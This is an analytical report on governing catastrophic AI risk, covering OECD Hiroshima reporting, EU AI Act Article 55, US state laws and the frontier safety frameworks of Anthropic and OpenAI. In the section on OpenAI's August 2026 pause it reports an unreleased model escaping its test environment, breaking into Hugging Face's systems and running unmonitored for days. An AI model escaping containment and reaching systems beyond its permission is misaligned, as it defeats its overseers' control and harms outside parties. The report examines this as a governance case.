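Question 1A, on thresholds, is the most important addition for Risk A. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* suggests two kinds of threshold, one based on what a model can do and the other on how severe the harm would be, judged by "impact, reversibility, scale". For the second kind, the OECD refers organisations to the NIST AI RMF and ISO 31000, even though both also count likelihood. The three criteria are much closer to the OECD's own definition of severity.

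An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its policies or decision criteria instead. A developer could therefore answer that a committee reviews severe risks case by case and still have a complete report.

This leniency has some justification. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions linked to the AI Action Summit in Paris, records participants' doubts about setting numerical limits like those in aviation. They argued that frontier models are new and keep changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to estimate easily. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it. That is a good reply, but asking companies only how they set their thresholds does not resolve the disagreement.

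### What the reports show

The OECD had published 60 reports by 19 November 2026, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026. They come from about 44 organisations, some of which have reported twice, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI promised a report in May but is not yet on the list, and neither Meta nor xAI is on it. To report, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's AI Principles, which excludes Chinese developers.

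Many of the others are far from frontier AI. The 2026 reports include one from the Paris transport operator RATP and one from a preparatory school in South Korea. This is because the OECD's definition of an "advanced" system covers almost anything that infers outputs from its inputs, whereas the G7 wrote the code for the most advanced models. Widening the framework helps customers compare suppliers of all sizes, but it also means that a growing share of the answers to question 1A will come from organisations whose systems could not cause a pandemic.

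The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first 20 reports. Organisations that build highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Larger technology companies focused more on systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them, while other organisations assessed the risks of particular applications. A few were exploring security concerns about artificial general intelligence. So the companies that most need to treat catastrophic risk separately reported doing so, even though the 2025 questionnaire had no question on thresholds.

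These are the companies' own accounts. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check whether the reporter is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove an organisation from the list if it acts inconsistently with its report or gave inaccurate information, but someone else would probably have to discover the problem.

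*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, reviews 24 reports from the first round and includes a survey of people who work on AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one was mainly about specific models. Several organisations marked questions as not applicable. The researchers conclude that this flexibility attracts a wide range of organisations but makes their reports hard to compare, and they recommend stronger verification.

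The lack of comparability between developers' reports matters more for Risk A than for Risk B. A hospital can compare the model's medical advice with that of competing models, but it cannot run a biological misuse test, so it has to rely on what each developer chooses to publish. Ranking the reports might help, but participants objected strongly, arguing that it would penalise honesty.

Tick boxes may make the second round of reports easier to compare. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, but does not seem to have published the results yet.

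### Article 55 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models as well as their uses. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the provider (roughly, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) can contest this.

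Risk A easily fits this definition, but Risk B probably does not. Although bad medical advice harms public health, the risk is not specific to the most capable models, because a weaker model would make the same mistakes more often.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
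- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The third duty still covers Risk B, since a person's death can be a serious incident. The developer would then have to report a death from its model's advice even though it never assessed medical errors as a systemic risk.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A business that adapts someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it makes a large change. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original model. The software company that retrained the developer's model for its homework helper would use far less than that,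 so the original developer would keep the duty to assess the pandemic risk.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU code

Article 55 does not define how much risk is unacceptable. Providers can find guidance on this in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, while other providers must demonstrate it another way. Most leading American and European developers signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

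The chapter has four specified systemic risks, which every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. A developer can't leave pandemic risk off its list because nobody on the team raised it, or because its questionnaire covered products rather than models. It must also include loss of control, which is missing from the OECD's box.

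The signatory then analyses each risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) assessment of AI companies, Measure 3.3 calls for modelling the risks with "at least state-of-the-art methods" and scenarios written beforehand. For Risk A, that means describing who would misuse the model and how, much as in NIST's draft on misuse.

The next measure covers estimating the probability and severity of the harm. A signatory may express the estimate as a score, a probability distribution or a risk matrix, and may use words instead of numbers. This permits the kind of grid that scored Risk A at 5 out of 25 in the earlier example. The grid is less of a problem here than in an ordinary register, because the signatory decides what to do about Risk A by comparing it with acceptance criteria written for that risk alone, not with Risk B's score.

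For each specified risk, these criteria must include tiers that the signatory defines by what a model can do and can measure. At least one tier must be a level the model has not yet reached. Here is how the developer might set them for biological misuse:

| Invented tier | What the model can do | What the developer requires before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps no more than a textbook | Ordinary safeguards |
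| 2 | Gets people with some laboratory training through steps where they would otherwise fail | Filters that specialist testers rarely get past, and secure model weights |
| 3 | Guides a novice through the whole process | No release |

The test results in the earlier example put the new model in tier 2. The developer must now decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as tests that missed some of the model's capabilities and safeguards that users later get around. If the testers got past the filters in one attempt out of ten and the developer had set a limit of one in a hundred, the risk would be unacceptable.

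In that case, a signatory should go ahead with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It must also improve the safeguards and then reassess the risks. The signatory also has to act if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. The OECD's sentence on stopping would not require a pause here.

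The main weakness is that the developer sets its own tiers and limits, so a lenient company could define tier 3 so that no model it plans to build would qualify. Still, the developer must justify its criteria in a written framework and give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, and the Office can demand more information or evaluate the model itself. Under NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, no government body sees a company's risk tolerance unless the company chooses to share it. It is still uncertain whether the AI Office will reject a framework for being too lax, since it has had the power to impose fines for only a few months.

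### State laws on frontier developers

The OECD's tables list no US state laws, so a developer would have to find these separately. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

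Risk B meets none of the conditions in this definition. In the example it kills 50 people in most years, which is not above the threshold of 50, and they die one at a time. Wrong medical advice is also not one of the three kinds of conduct. The definition would not cover Risk B even if it killed 500 people a year.

Risk A exceeds the statute's numerical threshold many times over, but the statute sets no probability above which a risk is "material". A developer could argue that a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year is immaterial, and critics could respond that 1,000 expected deaths a year are material. The statute also makes an exception for information that is already public in a substantially similar form, so the developer would also argue about how much risk its model adds beyond public sources.

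California requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, which gives it a reason to cite the NIST AI RMF. California does not set the thresholds or forbid a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a company worth $50 billion would probably lose more than that if it were publicly caught breaking its own commitments.

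New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. An earlier version would have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments appear to have removed that ban, which is a loss because it was the closest any of these state laws came to requiring developers to stop.

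Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which could address the main problem with the Hiroshima reports, that nobody checks them. An auditor could check whether the developer ran the biological tests it described and whether managers approved a release in breach of the developer's own rules. But like an auditor working from ISO/IEC 42001, this auditor would find less to report about a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework.

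All three laws may also change for reasons unrelated to their content. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### Credit for following a framework

Other states give companies some legal protection for following a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO's, instead of imposing separate duties for severe risks.

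Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly prohibits building or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as inciting crime or self-harm. A company that finds a violation through its own internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The profile covers chemical and biological information, but the law gives the same protection whatever priority the company assigns to that risk. The prohibitions are also unlikely to apply to a developer that does not intend to help anyone make a pathogen.

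Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, covered discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. It recognised the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for a company's risk management programme, and companies that found and corrected their own violations could use compliance with either one as part of a defence. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 and then took up a narrower replacement, so a company would need to check which of these provisions remain before relying on them.

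This approach gives ordinary companies a reason to adopt a risk framework, costs the state very little and spares legislators from writing technical rules. A hospital that adopts the NIST AI RMF to gain a legal defence may well catch more of the errors behind Risk B.

It offers almost nothing for Risk A. A developer could score the pandemic at 5 out of 25, rank it below a dozen customer complaints and still have a genuine NIST programme to show a court. If legislators want to reward companies for preparing for catastrophes, they would have to attach the credit to particular provisions, such as NIST's sentence on stopping, rather than to the framework as a whole.

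### What a table entry achieves

The OECD's Step 2 table refers to Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act and to four of the Hiroshima actions, including Action 1. Its Step 3 table cites Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The OECD also cites Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which covers the safety of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power.

Article 55 and the EU code treat Risk A very differently from the OECD text. The code lists biological misuse as a specified risk, requires the company to have measurable tiers, and requires it to hold the model back if the result is unacceptable. The OECD text has only Box 2.2, which leaves the ranking to the developer.

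The entry does not indicate how important it is to look up Article 55(1). The reference takes up one line in a table covering 18 frameworks and has the same format as the reference to ASEAN's guide. The OECD mentions obligations for general-purpose models with systemic risk but does not say what they are, and the tables for the first three steps do not cite the EU code. The Hiroshima entry lists only action numbers.

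A frontier developer that sells in the EU already has lawyers who know about Article 55, so the entry is least useful to the company that could cause the pandemic. It may be more useful to a smaller company about to train its first large model, or to a cloud provider's compliance team. The arrangement has one practical advantage, since the EU can revise its code without making the OECD's text out of date. The OECD could have kept this advantage and still added a sentence to Step 2.4 telling developers of the most capable models to use the separate criteria.

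The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page refers in turn to the due diligence guidance, stating that the questionnaire aligns with it and that organisations can tick it as one of the standards they use. The guidance does not help with question 1A, which a developer that ticks it would still have to answer.

### Investors and suppliers

Neither the fund that owns 5% of the developer nor the cloud company that supplies its computing power has duties under Article 55 as an investor or supplier. The Hiroshima code is for organisations that develop advanced systems, and the OECD cites it as an example of material that will not suit every company. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire has boxes for model developers, application developers and deployers, so a cloud company or a fund would have to tick "other".

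An investor or supplier that finds a developer to be high-risk can still ask it questions. The OECD recommends finding out whether the developer has committed itself to standards such as the Hiroshima code or the codes that accompany the EU's AI Act, what significant risks it has found, what criteria it uses to rank them, what it has done or plans to do about them, how it tracks the results, and what remedy, if any, it has provided. If the developer won't answer, the investor or supplier can turn to academic studies, NGO reports or AI safety ratings while it keeps asking.

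The published reports make this easier. The fund could read the developer's answer to question 1A, compare it with the previous year's and ask about anything that had become vaguer. It could ask which test result would count as reaching a threshold and who has the authority to delay a launch. The cloud company could go further by writing the answers into its contract, so that releasing a model above the developer's own threshold would be a breach.

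The developer would give the fullest account of its biological testing to the AI Office, not to its shareholders, so a fund that didn't want to rely on the developer's own claims would still need outside tests. None of these instruments sets a level of risk at which a fund or a cloud company should stop supplying money or computing power, so each has to decide that using the OECD's general advice on leverage and disengagement.

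## How frontier developers combine these frameworks with their own

A developer asked by an investor about thresholds will probably answer from its frontier safety framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, more than two years before the OECD AI Guidance. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies.

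METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the frameworks published by early 2025 (METR, 2025). The frameworks typically included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, limits on deployment, and conditions for halting. METR also noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

### Voluntary policies and legal documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two documents, one voluntary and one written for regulators. Anthropic's voluntary document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic explained that it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with that law and other legal requirements.

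OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* for the California law and the EU code, and said the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach.

Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophe differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately avoids any statutory definition. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same figures as California's law, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. The pandemic (Risk A) meets both definitions. An incident with 60 deaths would meet only OpenAI's, and Anthropic would deal with it in its compliance document. The bad medical advice (Risk B) meets neither definition, and Anthropic leaves such concerns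 to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Anthropic therefore already handles the two kinds of risk through different processes.

OpenAI's governance framework names ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF as standards that inform its approach. It does so in one sentence that cites no ISO clause or NIST function, so a reader can't tell which parts OpenAI adopted. Anthropic's policy names neither, but Anthropic reports on its voluntary commitments page that it has contributed to NIST's playbook for the AI RMF and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic would also meet California's requirement on standards through its compliance document, not this policy.

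Neither the *Responsible Scaling Policy* nor the *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions the OECD AI Guidance, although both companies issued these versions after February 2026. This is weak evidence about uptake, because a developer could use the guidance in purchasing or human rights work without citing it in a safety policy. Anthropic requires its suppliers to meet standards on labour, human rights and responsible sourcing, and to apply equivalent standards across their own supply chains. These requirements resemble OECD due diligence, but they cover Anthropic's suppliers, not the capabilities of its models. It is not known how many frontier developers use the OECD AI Guidance, though the tick boxes in the Hiroshima reports may give a first indication.

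### What the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover

Several large developers and cloud companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body, had certified its AI management system. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had announced its certificate two months earlier. Microsoft has one for its Azure cloud services and another for its Microsoft 365 assistants.

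| Company | What it presents as certified |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system, listed among credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |

It is unclear whether OpenAI is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. StackPosture, an unofficial tracker of companies' certificates, listed the certification as verified in June 2026. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a page updated in late July that lists the company's information security and privacy audits by product, does not include the standard. OpenAI may hold a certificate that it leaves off this page, or the tracker may be wrong.

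Most entries in the table are products. Certifying a product is useful to a hospital choosing a chat assistant, because the auditor has looked at how the supplier manages that service, but it is less useful for Risk A. Amazon Bedrock, for example, gives customers access to models from several developers, and a certificate for the service need not involve testing any of those models for biological misuse. AWS passed a follow-up audit in November 2025 with no findings, but that audit covered its management system.

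Anthropic's certificate could have a broader scope, since the company says it covers its management system and builds on the Responsible Scaling Policy. The announcement describes policies, testing, transparency and assigned responsibilities in general terms and does not mention dangerous capabilities. An auditor could still reasonably ask the hypothetical developer where its impact assessment addresses the pandemic, but none of the companies' announcements shows that an auditor asked a question like this.

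About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. The review covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer, like the ISO auditor, could approve a well-documented decision to take too much risk. A separate external review covers the substance of Anthropic's risk assessments. Anthropic aims to make this second review routine, but has to do it only when its most capable models are involved and it has cut significant information from the public report, or when the trust that helps govern the company asks for it.

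### Who decides

Anthropic publishes a report on catastrophic risk every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

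The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. This exception is well chosen, because every developer can make that argument at once, and a chief executive under commercial pressure may find it convenient.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees material changes to the governance framework, and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. Google DeepMind's process has stages that most corporate risk managers would find familiar. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* outlines them as early-warning tests, an assessment of the risk before and after safeguards, and a decision on whether to accept it.

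Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework describes a company-wide risk register. In both, a specialist group assesses catastrophic risk under its own criteria, and the results go to senior managers without first being ranked against other company risks, such as a data centre fire.

Information security is the main exception. OpenAI protects its model weights through a programme aligned with ISO/IEC 27001. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic proposed an executive risk council to oversee its security programmes, also in line with ISO/IEC 27001. Attackers may use the same methods, such as stolen passwords, to reach model weights and payroll data, so a company would gain little from having two security departments. One of the most important safeguards against Risk A therefore already depends on ordinary corporate risk management.

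### Outside assessments of the frameworks

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and ISO's guidance on AI risk. They found strengths in both. Developers had introduced predefined dangerous capabilities, tests that trigger action, and external evaluations, which rarely feature in risk management standards. But developers often left unclear what they meant by risk, why they chose a particular threshold, and how a test result translated into severity and likelihood.

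OpenAI has since answered part of this criticism. In its 2026 governance framework, the company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological and similar weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, though it gives no figures. It also treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company cannot rule out that it has. A developer using that rule would not need proof that its model could help someone cause a pandemic before adding safeguards.

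OpenAI and Anthropic also improve on much current practice by using a baseline from a fixed year, which doesn't shift with each new model. OpenAI judges whether a model helps a novice make a known biological threat by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares the present with a world in which people had only the best AI models of 2023.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public safety framework at three of the AI developers it assessed. It also noted that Anthropic's policy at the time specified no measures for identifying new kinds of risk before a model's release, although the company's red-teaming and rewards for finding flaws could help. Anthropic now has to state in each risk report how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess, but this doesn't require it to search for risks it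 has missed.

xAI was unusual in setting thresholds for catastrophic misuse in expected deaths and economic damage. Numbers of this kind make a framework easier to compare with the arithmetic used earlier for Risks A and B, provided that someone can estimate them.

Developers differ in how they tie safeguards to risk thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for cyber capabilities but not the threshold itself, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Meta listed examples of mitigations, such as filtering misuse and releasing a model in stages, but did not prescribe a fixed set. An outsider could check more easily whether Google had followed its plan than whether Meta had. This evidence comes from what companies publish and report about themselves, so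 a good assessment is limited evidence that the safeguards work.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A few weeks later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new form of monitoring, which uses roughly 20% more computing, for its most capable training runs.

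OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, another model then in development, might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore relied on a threshold from its own policy to explain why a model that had not yet harmed anyone called for stronger safeguards.

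The finding about Astra would probably call for a stop under NIST's sentence, if "Critical" means what the word suggests. It probably would not under the OECD's narrower sentence, which would have applied only if OpenAI had regarded the break-in as a severe harm.

OpenAI's legal document would also have been a poor substitute for its voluntary one. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An unreleased model that breaks out of a test, like the one that reached Hugging Face, might fall within that exception, but a legal dispute over this could last longer than the escape itself.

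The case also exposes a weakness in voluntary frameworks, because the company that writes one also interprets it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that outside safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyber risk, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only when a model could also operate independently for long periods, which this one had not shown it could do. The models in the Hugging Face incident reportedly ran on their own for days, so by July even OpenAI's reading seemed to require the safeguards. Yet the company admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

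OpenAI then announced that it was rewriting the framework, which Axios reported alongside several other changes to the company's safety practices. Rewriting a policy after it has failed is sensible, and the new monitoring was stricter. But a developer can also loosen its rules when they start to cost money. An outsider would have to compare the two versions line by line to tell whether OpenAI had fixed its rules or loosened them.

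### When Anthropic's policy requires a delay

Anthropic changed its rule on pausing development in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

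The policy now obliges Anthropic to delay development or release only for "highly capable" models, and only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when its competitors can all make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. Highly capable models are those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

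This matters a great deal for Risk A, because a model might help someone make a pathogen long before it could replace a company's researchers. Suppose the hypothetical developer adopted Anthropic's policy and then got the worrying test results from the earlier example. It would have to maintain strong protections, including filters, limits on access and constant testing for ways around them, but it would have no obligation to hold the model back. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still decide to do so, and Anthropic stresses that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. But any pause under those conditions would be a management decision, and an employee who wanted one couldn't cite a rule requiring it.

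GovAI's researchers think that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They add that the effect of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Their view is fair as a judgement of one company's candour, but it does less to reassure the people exposed to the risk, who would have preferred a commitment that Anthropic could keep.

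### One process or two

These cases give practical support to NIST's advice to manage AI risks together with other critical risks. Monitoring that adds 20% to the cost of computing takes resources from products, and only senior managers can approve that trade. A safety team with its own process and no claim on the budget might identify the problem precisely but get nothing done about it. Risk management standards emphasise giving the people responsible enough resources, but Ziosi and colleagues found that most frontier frameworks leave it unclear whether they will have them. Anthropic's current policy is better on this point because it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing resources.

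Ordinary risk management also has an established system of audit, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside review of its risk reports and calls its own attempt an experiment. A company that includes catastrophic risk in its main risk-management process gets experienced auditors, though few of them have expertise in virology.

Stock market listings could push developers in the same direction. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator, a step towards selling shares to the public. Listed companies have to tell investors about material risks to the business. A developer that does this every year would have some sort of company-wide account of catastrophic risk, though it would describe the danger to shareholders.

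The difference between shareholders' losses and everyone else's is the best reason for a separate process. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hypothetical developer spends $5 billion a year on computing and is considering a safeguard as expensive as OpenAI's monitoring, which would cost it $1 billion. Its own expected loss from Risk A is $5 million a year, so no safeguard at that price could pay for itself. If the developer instead counted every death at the $2 million used earlier for settlements, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year, and the safeguard would be worth buying if it removed more than half the risk. A manager who is responsible for the whole register and has a duty to protect the company would find the $5 million figure easier to defend.

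A risk register also requires a likelihood, which a developer may be unable to estimate honestly. Anthropic has moved away from lists of required controls for future models and now asks for a strong argument that a model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Such an argument might run to dozens of pages, with test results, assumptions and objections, and doesn't fit in a cell that accepts numbers from 1 to 5. However, OpenAI reports that it estimates probabilities for three categories of catastrophic risk. The difficulty is therefore more a reason to distrust a single number than to avoid recording one.

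Companies also improve their ordinary processes by learning from losses, but the developer in the example would not survive a pandemic to learn from it. Learning from serious but not catastrophic incidents may partly solve this problem, as when OpenAI changed its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident. Companies could do this through either kind of process if they recorded such warnings. A specialist team is more likely to recognise them, since a manager used to commercial losses may record a near-miss as an incident that cost nothing.

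Another reason for developers to keep separate frameworks is that they can revise them faster. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in the first seven months of 2026. Some of the changes were corrections that a slower process would have made only after several generations of models. However, with such frequent revision, a board that learned the rules in February may be working from an outdated version by July.

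Ziosi and colleagues recommend joining the two traditions, with the systematic procedures of the standards and the specific thresholds of the frontier frameworks. They want developers to decide in advance what a result can lead to, such as proceeding, strengthening safeguards, stopping development or withholding release. One way of doing this is to keep a separate assessment for catastrophic risk and have it report into the company's register. In the hypothetical developer's case, the two rows might look like this:

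| Field | Bad medical advice (Risk B) | Pandemic (Risk A) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 15 out of 25 | None, with a link to the separate assessment |
| What the owner reports | Complaints and corrected errors | Capability tier, and how often testers get past the filters |
| Limit | Set by the product team | Set before testing, with outside advice |
| Next review | Every quarter | Every new model, failed safeguard or near-miss |
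| Who may accept what remains | The head of the product | The chief executive, with the board's approval |

The board would then see the pandemic on the same list as every other risk, and the finance department would know that the safeguards needed funding. An ISO auditor could check that the row existed, that somebody had updated it for the latest model, and that the right people had signed it. But because the row would have no score, the developer could not lower the pandemic's priority by rating its likelihood as 1.

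Without the score, directors may skip a row that they can't compare with the others. A rule that any missed limit goes to the next board meeting would help. Ziosi and colleagues' proposal that tiers for different dangers should correspond to similar levels of risk would also help, because a director who understands tier 2 for biological misuse would then know roughly how worried to be about tier 2 for cyberattacks. Developers are still far from this. OpenAI, for example, still calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory.

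There is no evidence that any of these arrangements prevents catastrophes better than the others, and good evidence may never exist because there is no AI catastrophe on record. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the separate framework that the linked arrangement requires. Neither framework describes a row in a company-wide register, so outsiders can't tell whether that row exists.
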